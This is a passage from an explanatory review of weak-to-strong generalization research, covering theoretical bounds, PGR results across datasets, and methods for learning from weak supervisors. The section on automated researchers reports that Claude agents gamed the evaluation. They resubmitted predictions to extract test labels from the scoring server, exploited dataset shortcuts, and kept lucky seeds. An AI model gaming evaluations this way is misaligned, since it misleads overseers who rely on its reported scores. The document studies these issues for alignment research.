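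Suppose that most wrongly labelled items have correctly labelled neighbours. A robust student that copies a wrong label must also get those neighbours wrong, so it disagrees with the supervisor's correct labels on them and fits its training labels worse. Lang and colleagues call this property of the data "expansion" and measure it with a number c. Roughly, if a group contains half of the correctly labelled items, its neighbours must include more than c times half of the wrongly labelled ones.

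Their result on pseudolabel correction, which means fixing the supervisor's wrong labels, holds separately for each class of items:

student's error ≤ d + α(1 − 1.5c) + [2α / (1 − 2α)] · r

Here α is the supervisor's error rate on the class, not the weight in the confidence loss. The student disagrees with the weak labels at rate d, and r is the share of items on which it is not robust. The bound requires α to be below one half and d and r to be small enough.

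Suppose a supervisor is wrong 20% of the time and a robust student disagrees with it 20% of the time. With c = 0.9, the student's error is at most 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.35) = 0.13, which is lower than the supervisor's. With c = 0.5, the bound is 0.25, which doesn't guarantee that the student improves on its supervisor. Without any assumption about neighbours, the best available bound is 0.4, because the student might repeat all of the supervisor's mistakes and disagree only where the supervisor is right.

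A second theorem covers coverage expansion, in which the student does well on items that the supervisor left unlabelled. When every group expands fully (c = 1) and the student is robust everywhere, the bound on those items simplifies to

student's error ≤ (d − α) / (1 − 2α)

A perfect student would disagree with the supervisor as often as the supervisor is wrong, so d would equal α and the bound would be zero. If the supervisor is wrong 20% of the time and the student disagrees with it 26% of the time, the extra 6 percentage points must come from the student's own mistakes. Dividing those 6 points by 0.6 allows for cases where both make the same mistake, and gives a student error of at most 10%.

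Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a crude supervisor. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier that used features from a pretrained language model. On labelled reviews that were truly negative, the supervisor was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4% over five training runs. On labelled reviews that were truly positive, the student did no better than the supervisor, with an error rate of 35% in its worst run against the supervisor's 33%. Lang and colleagues' measure of expansion was much lower for the positive reviews (0.50 against 0.85), and their bound did not guarantee an improvement on them. On reviews the supervisor had not labelled, the student's worst error rates were 16% for negative reviews and 29% for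 positive ones, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The student's features matter as much as the labels. A student that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would then reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly and have no basis for labeling a review that contains neither word.

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study a simplified mathematical model in which the weak supervisor's labels approach random guessing as the problem grows. The student can represent its supervisor perfectly, so it could copy every error. With too few weak labels, the student also guesses at random, but past a certain number its error goes to zero because its features give more prominence to the true pattern than the supervisor's do. This result is more hopeful than the SciQ test, in which a student that could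 copy its supervisor hardly improved, but it depends on idealised features and a huge supply of labels. The proofs cover binary labels and multilabel tasks, where each item can have several labels. Wu and Sahai expect their techniques to extend eventually to tasks that require choosing one answer from many.

A small answer set is not necessary for every such theorem. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study regression, where the answer is a real number such as a price or a temperature. They measure error as the average squared difference and show that

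student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the weak labels it trained on. If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the student ends up 0.04 away from the supervisor, the student's error is at most 0.06.

The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The functions the student could learn form a region that contains the true function but not the supervisor's. Training takes the student to the point in the region nearest to the supervisor. The lines from that point to the supervisor and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider, so the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. The student's squared error is therefore lower than the supervisor's by at least the squared distance between student and supervisor.

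This result requires the region to be convex, meaning that the average of any two functions in it is also in it. The region is convex when training changes only the model's last linear layer. The true function must also lie inside the region, although Charikar and colleagues show that the result still holds approximately when it lies slightly outside.

In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the result to a wider family of losses that includes cross-entropy, so it also covers classification. They study weighted averages of several strong models for cases where the student's possible functions do not form a convex region, and get a similar result with an extra error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

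The disagreement between student and supervisor both measures the student's gain and limits it. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that, for classification into k classes, the student's error cannot fall below the supervisor's by more than a constant times √D, where D measures how far the student's predictions are from the supervisor's. Naive finetuning trains the student to make D small, so any gain depends on stopping before the student fully matches its supervisor or on using something like the confidence loss to encourage disagreement.

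*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model in which pretraining makes it possible for a student to disagree usefully with its supervisor. A student that starts from random weights fails even with correct labels, while one that starts close enough to the truth improves at first and then levels off at a point set by the supervisor's systematic bias. The researchers also tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of the Pythia and OLMo language models, and found that weak-to-strong gains appeared only after enough pretraining.

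The theorems of Lang and colleagues, Wu and Sahai, and Yao, Yang and colleagues all assume a finite set of labels or classes. Charikar and colleagues and Yao, Wang and colleagues assume that the answer is a single number, which is easy to compare and average even though it can take many values. Neither kind of proof extends naturally to text, because essays can't be averaged the way numbers can. One could treat every possible essay as a separate class, but two good writers would then disagree almost all the time, and all of that disagreement would count as error under the theorems.

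### When a larger answer set would help more

Averaging can work better with more possible answers. Suppose a supervisor choosing among 20 possible answers is right 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other 19. Each wrong answer then gets about 3% of the votes on average. Across 11 independent votes, the right answer gets more votes than any other about 87% of the time, compared with 25% for a supervisor with the same accuracy on yes-or-no questions.

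At least four of the 11 votes are right in 70% of cases, and the right answer then almost never loses. Exactly three are right in 18% of cases, and the right answer still wins outright 87% of the time, because the eight wrong votes rarely include three for the same answer. With two right votes, the right answer wins only about 10% of the time. With one, it can never win outright, because the ten wrong votes give at least one other answer as many votes.

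The comparison favors the larger set a little, because 40% accuracy is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question and far better than guessing with 20 options. Comparing the same supervisor in both formats is fairer. Suppose it knows the answer a fifth of the time and otherwise guesses at random. It is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions and 24% of the time with 20 options. Taking 11 independent votes raises its yes-or-no accuracy to 75%, a gain of 15 points. With 20 options, accuracy rises to about 51%, a gain of 27 points, even if every tie counts as a failure.

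Larger answer sets can also help a student correct a supervisor that is wrong more than half the time. Lang and colleagues require the supervisor to be right on most items of each class, and a supervisor with 40% accuracy cannot meet that condition. But the right answer can win a vote with less than half the votes if the supervisor's mistakes are scattered across the other answers.

Mistakes often cluster on one wrong answer. If 40% of the votes go to the right answer, 40% go to one tempting wrong answer and the rest are spread around, the right answer can win at most half the time, however many votes there are. Common misconceptions produce this pattern, and the distractors in a multiple-choice test are written to attract wrong answers. The 2023 chess puzzles allowed many possible moves, yet students gained almost nothing from the weakest supervisors, so a large answer set does not guarantee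 a gain.

Voting also needs some way to tell that two answers are the same. That is easy for chess moves or numbers, and researchers routinely do it with the final answers to mathematics problems. But 11 essays will all be different, so each will get one vote. The essays could be grouped by meaning, for example by which policy they recommend, but a person or model would have to decide what counts as the same. A supervisor that cannot judge the essays well may also group them badly. And essays that share the most popular recommendation might give different arguments for it, only some of which are sound.

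A short list helps mainly because its answers are easy to compare. Every "incorrect" matches every other "incorrect", researchers can know how many there should be, and the opposite of each answer is also on the list. With a list of 20 short answers, matching is still easy and errors spread more widely, but no answer has a single opposite. Free text, taken as a whole, has none of these properties.

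### How much of the supervisor ends up in the data

Labels also pass on less of the supervisor than demonstrations do. A yes-or-no label contains none of the supervisor's wording or reasoning, and none of its knowledge beyond what went into that verdict. Labels can still reflect a bias, such as a preference for long answers, but the student has to learn it from many examples.

If the supervisor writes a 500-token demonstration, naive finetuning trains the student to predict every token. Most of the tokens reflect how the supervisor writes and what it thinks to mention, and they may include a weak argument that the student would never have made. Training still averages over many demonstrations, so the student will rarely repeat a typing error that the supervisor makes once in a thousand answers. But the supervisor's habits appear in every answer, so training on more demonstrations reinforces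 them.

The confidence loss would also be harder to use on open-ended outputs. When there are only two labels, a student that disagrees with one must favor the other, but its disagreement with an essay could concern one step, the whole approach, or only the style. Using the loss would then require a way to decide which of these disagreements to trust.

The 2023 test that put the supervisor's label into every question gives one hint of how much this might matter. Even the confidence loss recovered only about 5% of the gap on average, compared with around 80% on the original tasks. Demonstrations don't put the answer in the question, but they give the student far more material for learning how its supervisor behaves.

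## How large are the gains when answers are short and fixed?

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested naive finetuning on 22 yes-or-no language datasets, on chess puzzles, and on the comparisons between chat replies that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The gains differed greatly between the three settings.

| Setting | What the student gives | PGR with naive finetuning | As the student grows |
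|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets (median of 22) | Yes or no | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
| Chat preferences | Which of two replies is better | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little change |

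Answer format alone does not explain this order. The student gained least on preferences, except when the chess supervisor was very weak. If a short list of answers were enough to produce a large gain, preferences should have come close to the language datasets and chess should have come last, because chess was the only task where the student generated its answer.

Burns and colleagues left open what causes the gap between the language datasets and the preference data. They suspected that salience, or how prominently the pretrained model already represents a concept, matters. Whether a science claim is true may be more salient than what OpenAI's raters liked. Preference items are also longer, since each contains a conversation and two whole replies, so a one-word verdict requires long and sometimes difficult reading.

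The student lost some of its gains later in training. Stopping each run when the student's test accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 0.15 on the language datasets and about 0.05 on preferences. A real supervisor could not do this, because finding the peak requires correct answers.

Finetuning on weak labels also changed the student in ways its answers did not fully reflect. On some of the language datasets, the researchers trained linear probes on correct labels. A probe on the pretrained model reached 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for finetuning the whole model on correct labels. A probe on the model finetuned only on weak labels reached 78%, noticeably better than the student's own answers.

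### Additions that helped in some settings

The best-known result of the 2023 work came from the confidence loss, which lets the student's predictions differ from its supervisor's labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap.

In bootstrapping, a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for a larger one still, until the chain reaches the final student. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models. This helped considerably on chess, where naive finetuning worked well only across small gaps between models. The larger students gained most, and their accuracy kept rising with size instead of levelling off as it had under naive finetuning. In early tests, bootstrapping brought only small improvements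 on the language datasets and none on preferences.

Generative finetuning was the addition that helped with preferences. Before showing the student any weak labels, the researchers trained it to predict the text of the conversations and replies, ignoring which reply the raters had preferred. This was meant to make the quality of a reply more salient to the model. PGR rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. When the researchers also stopped training at the best moment, PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4, close to the results in the other two settings.

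That gain may be overstated. People or stronger models wrote some of the replies, so the student may have learned something about good answers that a weak supervisor could not have taught it. The researchers suggested collecting replies only from weaker models but left that for later work.

### The same tasks with open models

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where there was a performance gap to recover. These results are not directly comparable with the 2023 ones because EleutherAI measured how well models ranked correct items above incorrect ones, not their accuracy.

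Improving on the basic result proved difficult. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but a test of the average difference gave p = 0.135, which is weak evidence of a real effect. EleutherAI estimated that its models were in the size range where the loss had little effect in 2023. Training a fresh copy of the student on the first student's answers did not consistently help, and deleting the 10% of labels that disagreed most with a probe's predictions gave worse results than keeping them.

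EleutherAI suggested that plain weak-to-strong training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports results that are hard to reconcile with this, since its Qwen-14B students ended far below their ceilings on three of the 2023 datasets.

| Dataset | Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Naive student | Ceiling | Naive PGR | PGR with confidence loss |
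|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 78.9% | 80.9% | 89.9% | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 79.1% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

All six rows use the same student and the same two-way output, yet the naive PGR ranges from 0.04 to 0.46. The smallest gain was on BoolQ, whose questions people originally asked in yes-or-no form. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, the confidence loss worsened the BoolQ result, although Burns and colleagues recommended it for such wide gaps between supervisor and student.

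The same researchers, at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, proposed using weak labels only where the student needs them. They trained the student to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. When that estimate exceeded 0.8, they replaced the weak label with the student's own answer. Otherwise, they smoothed the weak label towards the labels of similar questions. PGR rose to 0.65, 0.15 and 0.35 on the three datasets under GPT-2, and to 0.71, 0.41 and 0.45 under Qwen-1.8B.

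The estimator learned from correct answers to a different set of questions, ARC, so the method assumes that a model's ability to predict which questions it can answer carries over from one task to another. This largely held for BoolQ and CosmosQA. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the estimator scored 47.7, where guessing would score 50. Even an estimator trained on GSM8K reached only 69.3.

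### What automated researchers achieved

By 2026, AI agents were searching for weak-to-strong methods. Wen and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. They chose small models with a clear gap between them so that each training run would take less than two hours.

Each of their three yes-or-no test sets, on chat preferences, mathematics and code, had a second split from a different source or of a different difficulty. For example, models trained on ordinary mathematics problems also had to judge solutions to problems from AIME, an American competition.

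Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods:

- training on all the weak labels
- training only on the confident ones
- unsupervised elicitation, which starts from the student's own answers
- training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge

Their best PGR on the chat preferences was 0.23.

Each agent then got its own workspace, a vague research direction, and access to a forum for sharing results and a server that returned the PGR of any predictions the agent submitted. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and read one another's findings without a prescribed workflow. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. Agents without separate starting directions converged on similar ideas and did worse, though Anthropic reports that they still nearly tripled the human result.

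The agents could submit as often as they liked, and the scores guided their search. The 0.97 was measured on the same data, so the test set was in effect a validation set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. In 2023, Burns and colleagues had also checked their methods against correct answers many times, but they held out their largest model and about half of the language datasets.

Trying the ideas on new data is therefore a better test. The researchers took two ideas found on chat preferences and applied them to mathematics and code, adjusting settings but not the methods. The best idea recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the best human-tuned result there. The second recovered 0.75 on mathematics but scored below zero on code. It relied heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much poorer on code.

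### Two of the agents' methods

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' ideas in detail. The two with the highest PGR both depend on the task having exactly two possible answers.

The first, with a PGR of 0.93, combines a form of trial and error with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which searches a model's activations for a "true or false" direction without using labels.

1. Show the student every pair of replies in both orders, and train a CCS probe on each layer of its activations. Keep the layer with the lowest loss.
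2. Name the probe's two groups in whichever way agrees with most of the weak labels.
3. Give each training pair a weight. Where probe and supervisor agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. Where they disagree, it is close to zero, because at least one of them must be wrong.
4. Draw a new training set according to these weights, with both orders of each pair, and train the student on it once.
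5. Nudge the student's weights in a random direction and in the opposite direction. Score both versions on 200 unlabelled pairs, move towards the better one, and repeat.
6. Run the whole procedure with 16 random seeds and combine the results.

The score in step 5 rewards answers that are firm and that reverse when the replies change places. For one pair it is

score = (1 − |p − (1 − q)|) · |2p − 1|

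where p is the probability that A is better with A shown first, and q is the probability that B is better once B is in first place. A student with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2 scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A student that favours whichever reply comes first, with p = q = 0.9, scores only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and one that is undecided at 0.5 scores 0.

The two-way label matters most in steps 1, 2 and 5. Step 1 needs mutually exclusive answers, step 2 needs only one choice between two namings, and step 5 treats a probability far from one half as confidence. Resampling and combining seeds would work with any output that can be scored. Step 5 doesn't use the weak supervisor, so only the earlier steps can steer the student away from a strong but mistaken preference, such as one for longer replies.

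The second method, with a PGR of 0.78, treats each weak label as a noisy version of a hidden correct label. It is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the hidden labels and refitting a model to those estimates.

The agents' code first asks the untrained student to choose between A and B under several prompts and in both orders, and uses the strength of its preferences to set a starting probability that A is better for each pair. Next, it estimates how often the supervisor picks A when A is better and how often it picks A when B is better. Both rates vary from pair to pair, depending on factors such as the supervisor's confidence and how steady the student's preference is across prompts. The code then uses Bayes' rule to combine the starting probability with the supervisor's choice.

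Suppose the supervisor picks A. The student's starting probability for A is 0.3, and the supervisor's two rates are 0.7 and 0.4. The corrected probability is

0.3 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.21 / 0.49 ≈ 0.43

so the training target now leans slightly towards B. If the two rates were equal, the supervisor's pick would carry no information, and the probability would stay at 0.3. The code trains the student on these targets, uses the trained student to re-estimate the supervisor's error rates, and does this twice.

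Describing a supervisor's mistakes on a task with two labels takes two error rates for each kind of item. With 20 possible answers, it takes 380, one for each way of mistaking one answer for another. Free text has no fixed list of possible mistakes whose rates could be estimated.

One of the agents' much simpler ideas was to train the student for two rounds on the half of the data where the supervisor was most confident, then for three rounds on all the data at half the learning rate. It reached 0.68, although it closely resembles a baseline the researchers had spent a week tuning. Part of the agents' advantage may therefore have come from the number of variants they could try and score, though the full method still did much better.

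### Shortcuts in the mathematics and code sets

Wen and colleagues ran the search only on chat preferences because the agents found ways to solve the other two datasets without using the supervisor or the student's knowledge.

On mathematics, each problem came with several solutions, and the most common final answer was often correct, so an agent could mark solutions by counting answers. Anthropic reports that one agent told the student to do this. On code, the researchers had mixed solutions from several models so that no single writing style would reveal the label. An agent grouped the solutions by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct programs. Agents also wrote unit tests, ran the programs and read the results.

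The researchers had tried to prevent shortcuts. In the code set, for instance, they had balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, but none of them predicted the shortcuts the agents found. Testing on the second data split didn't expose these shortcuts either, because the most common answer also tends to be right on competition problems. A high PGR here was therefore not evidence that weak supervision had worked.

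The binary format made one kind of cheating especially easy. An agent could submit its predictions twice, changing only its answer to one test item, and the version with the higher PGR had the correct label. Agents used this method to get the labels of the five items they were least sure of. With 20 possible answers, the same method could take 20 submissions, and with free text there would be no fixed list of answers to try. In another case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best by chance, and used it to label data for the next model. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the set-up.

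### No measurable gain on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues also tried the agents' EM method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using a dataset of preferences about how helpful chat replies were. The score improved by half a point, which was within the noise. The method depends on the untrained model clearly favoring one reply over the other, and on this data Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had asked the model only for a one-token choice between A and B. They think letting it reason before choosing might have worked better, but they had not tried this.

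The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* and Anthropic's own summary both describe this as a failure of the best method. According to the full write-up, the method tested was EM, which had a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences. If so, the trial left the methods that reached 0.93 and 0.97 untested at production scale. Still, gains were small on OpenAI's preference data in 2023 and on Anthropic's in 2026, while PGR reached 0.97 with two small models and a mixture of public preference datasets.

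A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 a different task. They trained models to stop specific kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception or flattering the user. Claude Sonnet 5, used in the same way on an early version of Opus 4.8, needed only about 2,400 training examples to bring it close to the released model's scores on the ten failures studied. A less capable model improved a more capable one, but benchmarks guided the work, so the result does not show that weak labels transfer to production models.

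### When the data are less convenient

The datasets behind most of these figures share some helpful properties. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) name three: no feature of the data stands out more than truth, correct and incorrect items are balanced, and every item has a well-defined answer. They built datasets that lacked each property in turn, then tested label-free methods and methods that train on easy items to do well on hard ones. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods recovered only part of the loss. These were not strictly weak-to-strong experiments, but the first step of the agents' best-documented method comes from the label-free family.

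An earlier experiment shows that a method can fail completely on a two-way choice when the concept is not salient. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used pairs of poems in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had to judge which poem was better without labels, and the method failed because the model could not have known about this preference. A weak supervisor might pass on such a preference, but the student would then be learning something new rather than revealing what it already knew.

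Supervisors also have to label data different from their training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, the image classifier AlexNet learned from ordinary photographs and then labelled images for a stronger student model. When AlexNet labelled ordinary photographs, the student reached 66.8% accuracy, compared with 54.9% for AlexNet and a ceiling of 74.5%, a PGR of about 0.6. When AlexNet labelled corrupted photographs, the student ended up less accurate than AlexNet on 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption. The average PGR was about 0.02 when the supervisor labelled images from new camera locations, new hospitals or a different period.

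The effect on text was smaller and easy to misinterpret. The supervisors labeled product reviews written by people whose reviews were not in their training data.

| Supervisor and student | Reviewers | Student's gain | Gap to the ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B and 8B | Familiar | 0.5 points | 1.6 points | 0.31 |
| Llama, 1B and 8B | New | 0.4 points | 4.0 points | 0.11 |
| Qwen, 0.5B and 7B | Familiar | 0.9 points | 1.7 points | 0.53 |
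| Qwen, 0.5B and 7B | New | 1.4 points | 4.4 points | 0.30 |

PGR fell by about two thirds for the Llama pair and about two fifths for the Qwen pair, mainly because the gap had grown. The students gained about as many points as before, and the Qwen student gained more. The comparison is rough because the new reviewers also had more training data.

The researchers' remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors that differ only in their random starting points. The student trains first on items that all the supervisors label the same way, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. With three supervisors, this raised the average PGR on the shifted images to 0.16. Agreement is easy to check when the answers come from a list.

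*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies the same problem in reward models. It trains a supervisor, a student and a ceiling model on one source of preferences, then tests them under a shift in preferences.

A related difficulty arises when an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the right label, as when one model wrote most of the faulty programs in a code dataset. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies cases where exceptions to this pattern are rare, either in the supervisor's training data or in the data it labels. When the student did not improve as hoped, retraining it on the items it was most confident about helped substantially and consistently, without requiring anyone to mark the exceptions.

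PGR can hide another kind of failure, because it compares the student with its supervisor and not with the student's own accuracy before training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports tasks on which weak-to-strong training made the student less accurate. Such a student could still have a positive PGR if it outscored its supervisor. How similar the two models were before training strongly predicted the change in accuracy. The study also separates elicitation, where the gain comes from what the student already knew, from gains that come from knowledge the supervisor had and the student lacked.

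More accurate supervisors generally produced better students in the distribution-shift experiments on images, but the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues that a student's gain depends on how the supervisor's labels combine with what the student can already represent. Filtering the labels can change which supervisor is best.

Fewer experiments use people as the weak supervisors. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes one on a fixed-label task at which pretrained models far outperform people. Five annotators labelled 48 examples for use in prompts and 100 for testing. Their labels were perfectly consistent, but only 53.8% of the prompt labels and 60% of the test labels were correct. Neither prompting with the human labels nor commercial post-training brought out the models' full ability.

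## Do the gains survive when the student must write out long reasoning?

Mathematics problems, programming tasks and simulated errands require the student to write out many steps, but researchers can still check the final number, what the program does, or whether the errand got done. Researchers began testing weak supervision on such tasks in 2024. Naively finetuning the student on the supervisor's written work gave unreliable gains and sometimes made the student worse. Students did better when researchers used the final results to choose which of that work to train on.

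### What changes when the student copies a solution

Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, give the example of a school problem in which Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many, so John has 25. A weak model left out the doubling and answered 10 + 5 = 15.

In a yes-or-no experiment, this mistake would reach the student as one wrong label, saying that 15 is correct. When the student learns to write the solution itself, naive finetuning minimises

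loss = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the weak solution, and π is the probability the student gives to each token. This makes the student more likely to start with "10 + 5". The remaining tokens follow sensibly from that start, because 10 and 5 do make 15. So the student practises correct addition while it learns to ignore a condition in the question.

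Small errors also add up over a long solution. If a student gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, a ten-step solution is entirely right about 90% of the time. If copying lowers the rate to 96% per step, that falls to about 66%. A student that guesses would get half the answers right on a balanced yes-or-no test but almost no long solutions right.

A worked solution contains useful things that a label does not, such as how to break a problem into parts. A student could learn these things even from a supervisor whose arithmetic is poor.

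### School mathematics with Llama 2

Yang and colleagues used Llama 2 70B as the student, with Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B as weak supervisors. As in the 2023 experiments, each supervisor learned from correct solutions to half of the training problems, and the student saw only the supervisor's solutions to the other half. They tested the models on the word problems in GSM8K and the harder competition problems in MATH.

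With Gemma 2B as the supervisor, the results on GSM8K were as follows.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, the supervisor | 25.2% |
| Student after naive finetuning | 29.0% |
| Student with four weak solutions in its prompt, no finetuning | 56.5% |
| Student finetuned on selected solutions, best version | 60.1% |

After seeing a few solutions, even unreliable ones, the student could already solve more than half the problems. Naive finetuning on the full set of weak solutions suppressed most of that ability. On MATH, the naively finetuned student scored 10.0%, below its supervisor's 11.6%, so PGR was negative. Yang and colleagues considered the 2023 confidence loss unsuitable here because it was designed for fixed labels.

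### Selecting solutions by matching final answers

The remedy was to keep a weak solution only if the student, prompted with a few examples, reached the same final answer. This did not require knowing whether either answer was correct. The four made-up results below cover the main cases.

| Problem | Weak model | Student | Correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John's roommates | 15 | 25 | 25 | Dropped |
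| Cost of 12 pens at 3 for $2 | $8 | $8 | $8 | Kept |
| Posts for a 30-metre fence, one every 5 metres | 7 | 6 | 7 | Dropped |
| Original price of a shirt that costs $40 after 20% off | $48 | $48 | $50 | Kept |

The filter removes the roommates mistake but also discards a correct solution to the fence problem. It keeps the shirt mistake because both models added 20% to the sale price. It cannot detect a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning.

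Suppose the supervisor solves 25% of 7,000 problems and the student 56%, independently of each other. Both are right on 980 problems and both are wrong on 2,310. If they give the same wrong number on a tenth of those 2,310, a filter that keeps only solutions with matching final answers keeps 1,211, and 81% of them are correct, compared with 25% before filtering. The filter works because wrong numbers, unlike wrong yes-or-no labels, rarely match.

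The researchers finetuned the student on the matching weak solutions, on its own matching solutions, or on both. On GSM8K they then repeated the process with the improved students. On MATH, too few answers matched, so they added randomly chosen solutions that had not passed the filter.

The method beat naive finetuning by about 31 points on GSM8K, but it beat prompting by less than 4. With more carefully chosen examples in the prompt, prompting alone reached 64.1% and finetuning on the selected solutions reached 64.8%. Filtering therefore helped mostly by stopping finetuning from damaging an ability that a short prompt could already bring out.

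### Learning from the supervisor's mistakes

In the second stage, Yang and colleagues used the weak solutions they had filtered out. They sampled several solutions to each problem from the improved student and treated its most common answer as correct if it appeared often enough.

Suppose eight of the student's ten samples give 25 as the number of John's roommates, and the required share is 60%. One of those eight becomes the preferred solution, and the weak model's "10 + 5 = 15" becomes the rejected one. If the weak model's answer had also been 25, its solution would have been preferred and a student sample with a different answer rejected. Preference training makes the student more likely to write the preferred solution and less likely to write the rejected one.

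Training on pairs of solutions raised the student's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.0% to 64.5% with Gemma 2B as the supervisor, and from 62.6% to 66.2% with Llama 2 7B. When both solutions in every pair came from the student, accuracy in the Llama 2 7B case fell slightly, from 62.6% to 62.4%. The student therefore learned something from the weak model's mistakes that it did not learn from its own samples.

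On MATH, the same training method lowered accuracy with all three supervisors, for example from 14.2% to 11.6% with Gemma 2B. A variant raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 11 questions on a 500-question test. On the hardest MATH problems, though, the resulting student beat the ceiling model.

Yang and colleagues also tried Llama 3 8B Instruct supervising Llama 3 70B on OlympicArena, a harder set of competition problems. They left out programming problems and those that needed expert evaluation, so each of the 313 test questions had a final answer to compare. The supervisor got 37 right, the naively finetuned student 39, the student finetuned on filtered solutions 40, and the student after preference training 49.

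### Overfitting, and what filtering throws away

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, select solutions by the weak model's confidence, without input from the student. The weak model solves each problem ten times, and its most common final answer is used. If seven of the ten solutions reach that answer, its confidence is 70%. Only problems above a chosen confidence go into training.

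Raising the confidence threshold made the weak model's remaining answers more accurate, but past a certain point the student got worse. The weak model is confident mostly on easy problems, so the filter tended to remove hard ones. Average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a scale of 1 to 5, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

To recover the hard problems, the researchers had the finetuned student solve the discarded problems, kept the answers on which its samples agreed, and trained a fresh copy of the student on everything they had kept.

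| Supervisor and student | Test | Naive PGR | PGR after filtering | PGR after adding hard problems back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | GSM8K | 0.07 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | MATH | 0.36 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek, 7B and 67B | GSM8K | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek, 7B and 67B | MATH | 0.66 | 1.20 | 1.27 |

Some of these PGRs are calculated from a small gap between supervisor and ceiling. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, the reported accuracies and PGRs imply a gap of only about 5.6 points, so a PGR of 1.21 means that the student, at 81.5% accuracy, beat the ceiling by about one point. Yang and colleagues had also found that examples in the prompt brought out most of Llama 3 70B's ability on both benchmarks, so finetuning on weak solutions may not have been necessary.

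Fitting a weak supervisor closely is not always harmful. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a small experiment with labels in which the outcome depended on the amount of data. A student with 75 weakly labelled examples fitted them perfectly and did about as well as its supervisor on new data. With 2,000 examples, the student outperformed the supervisor, and with 20,000 it did so early in training but then got worse.

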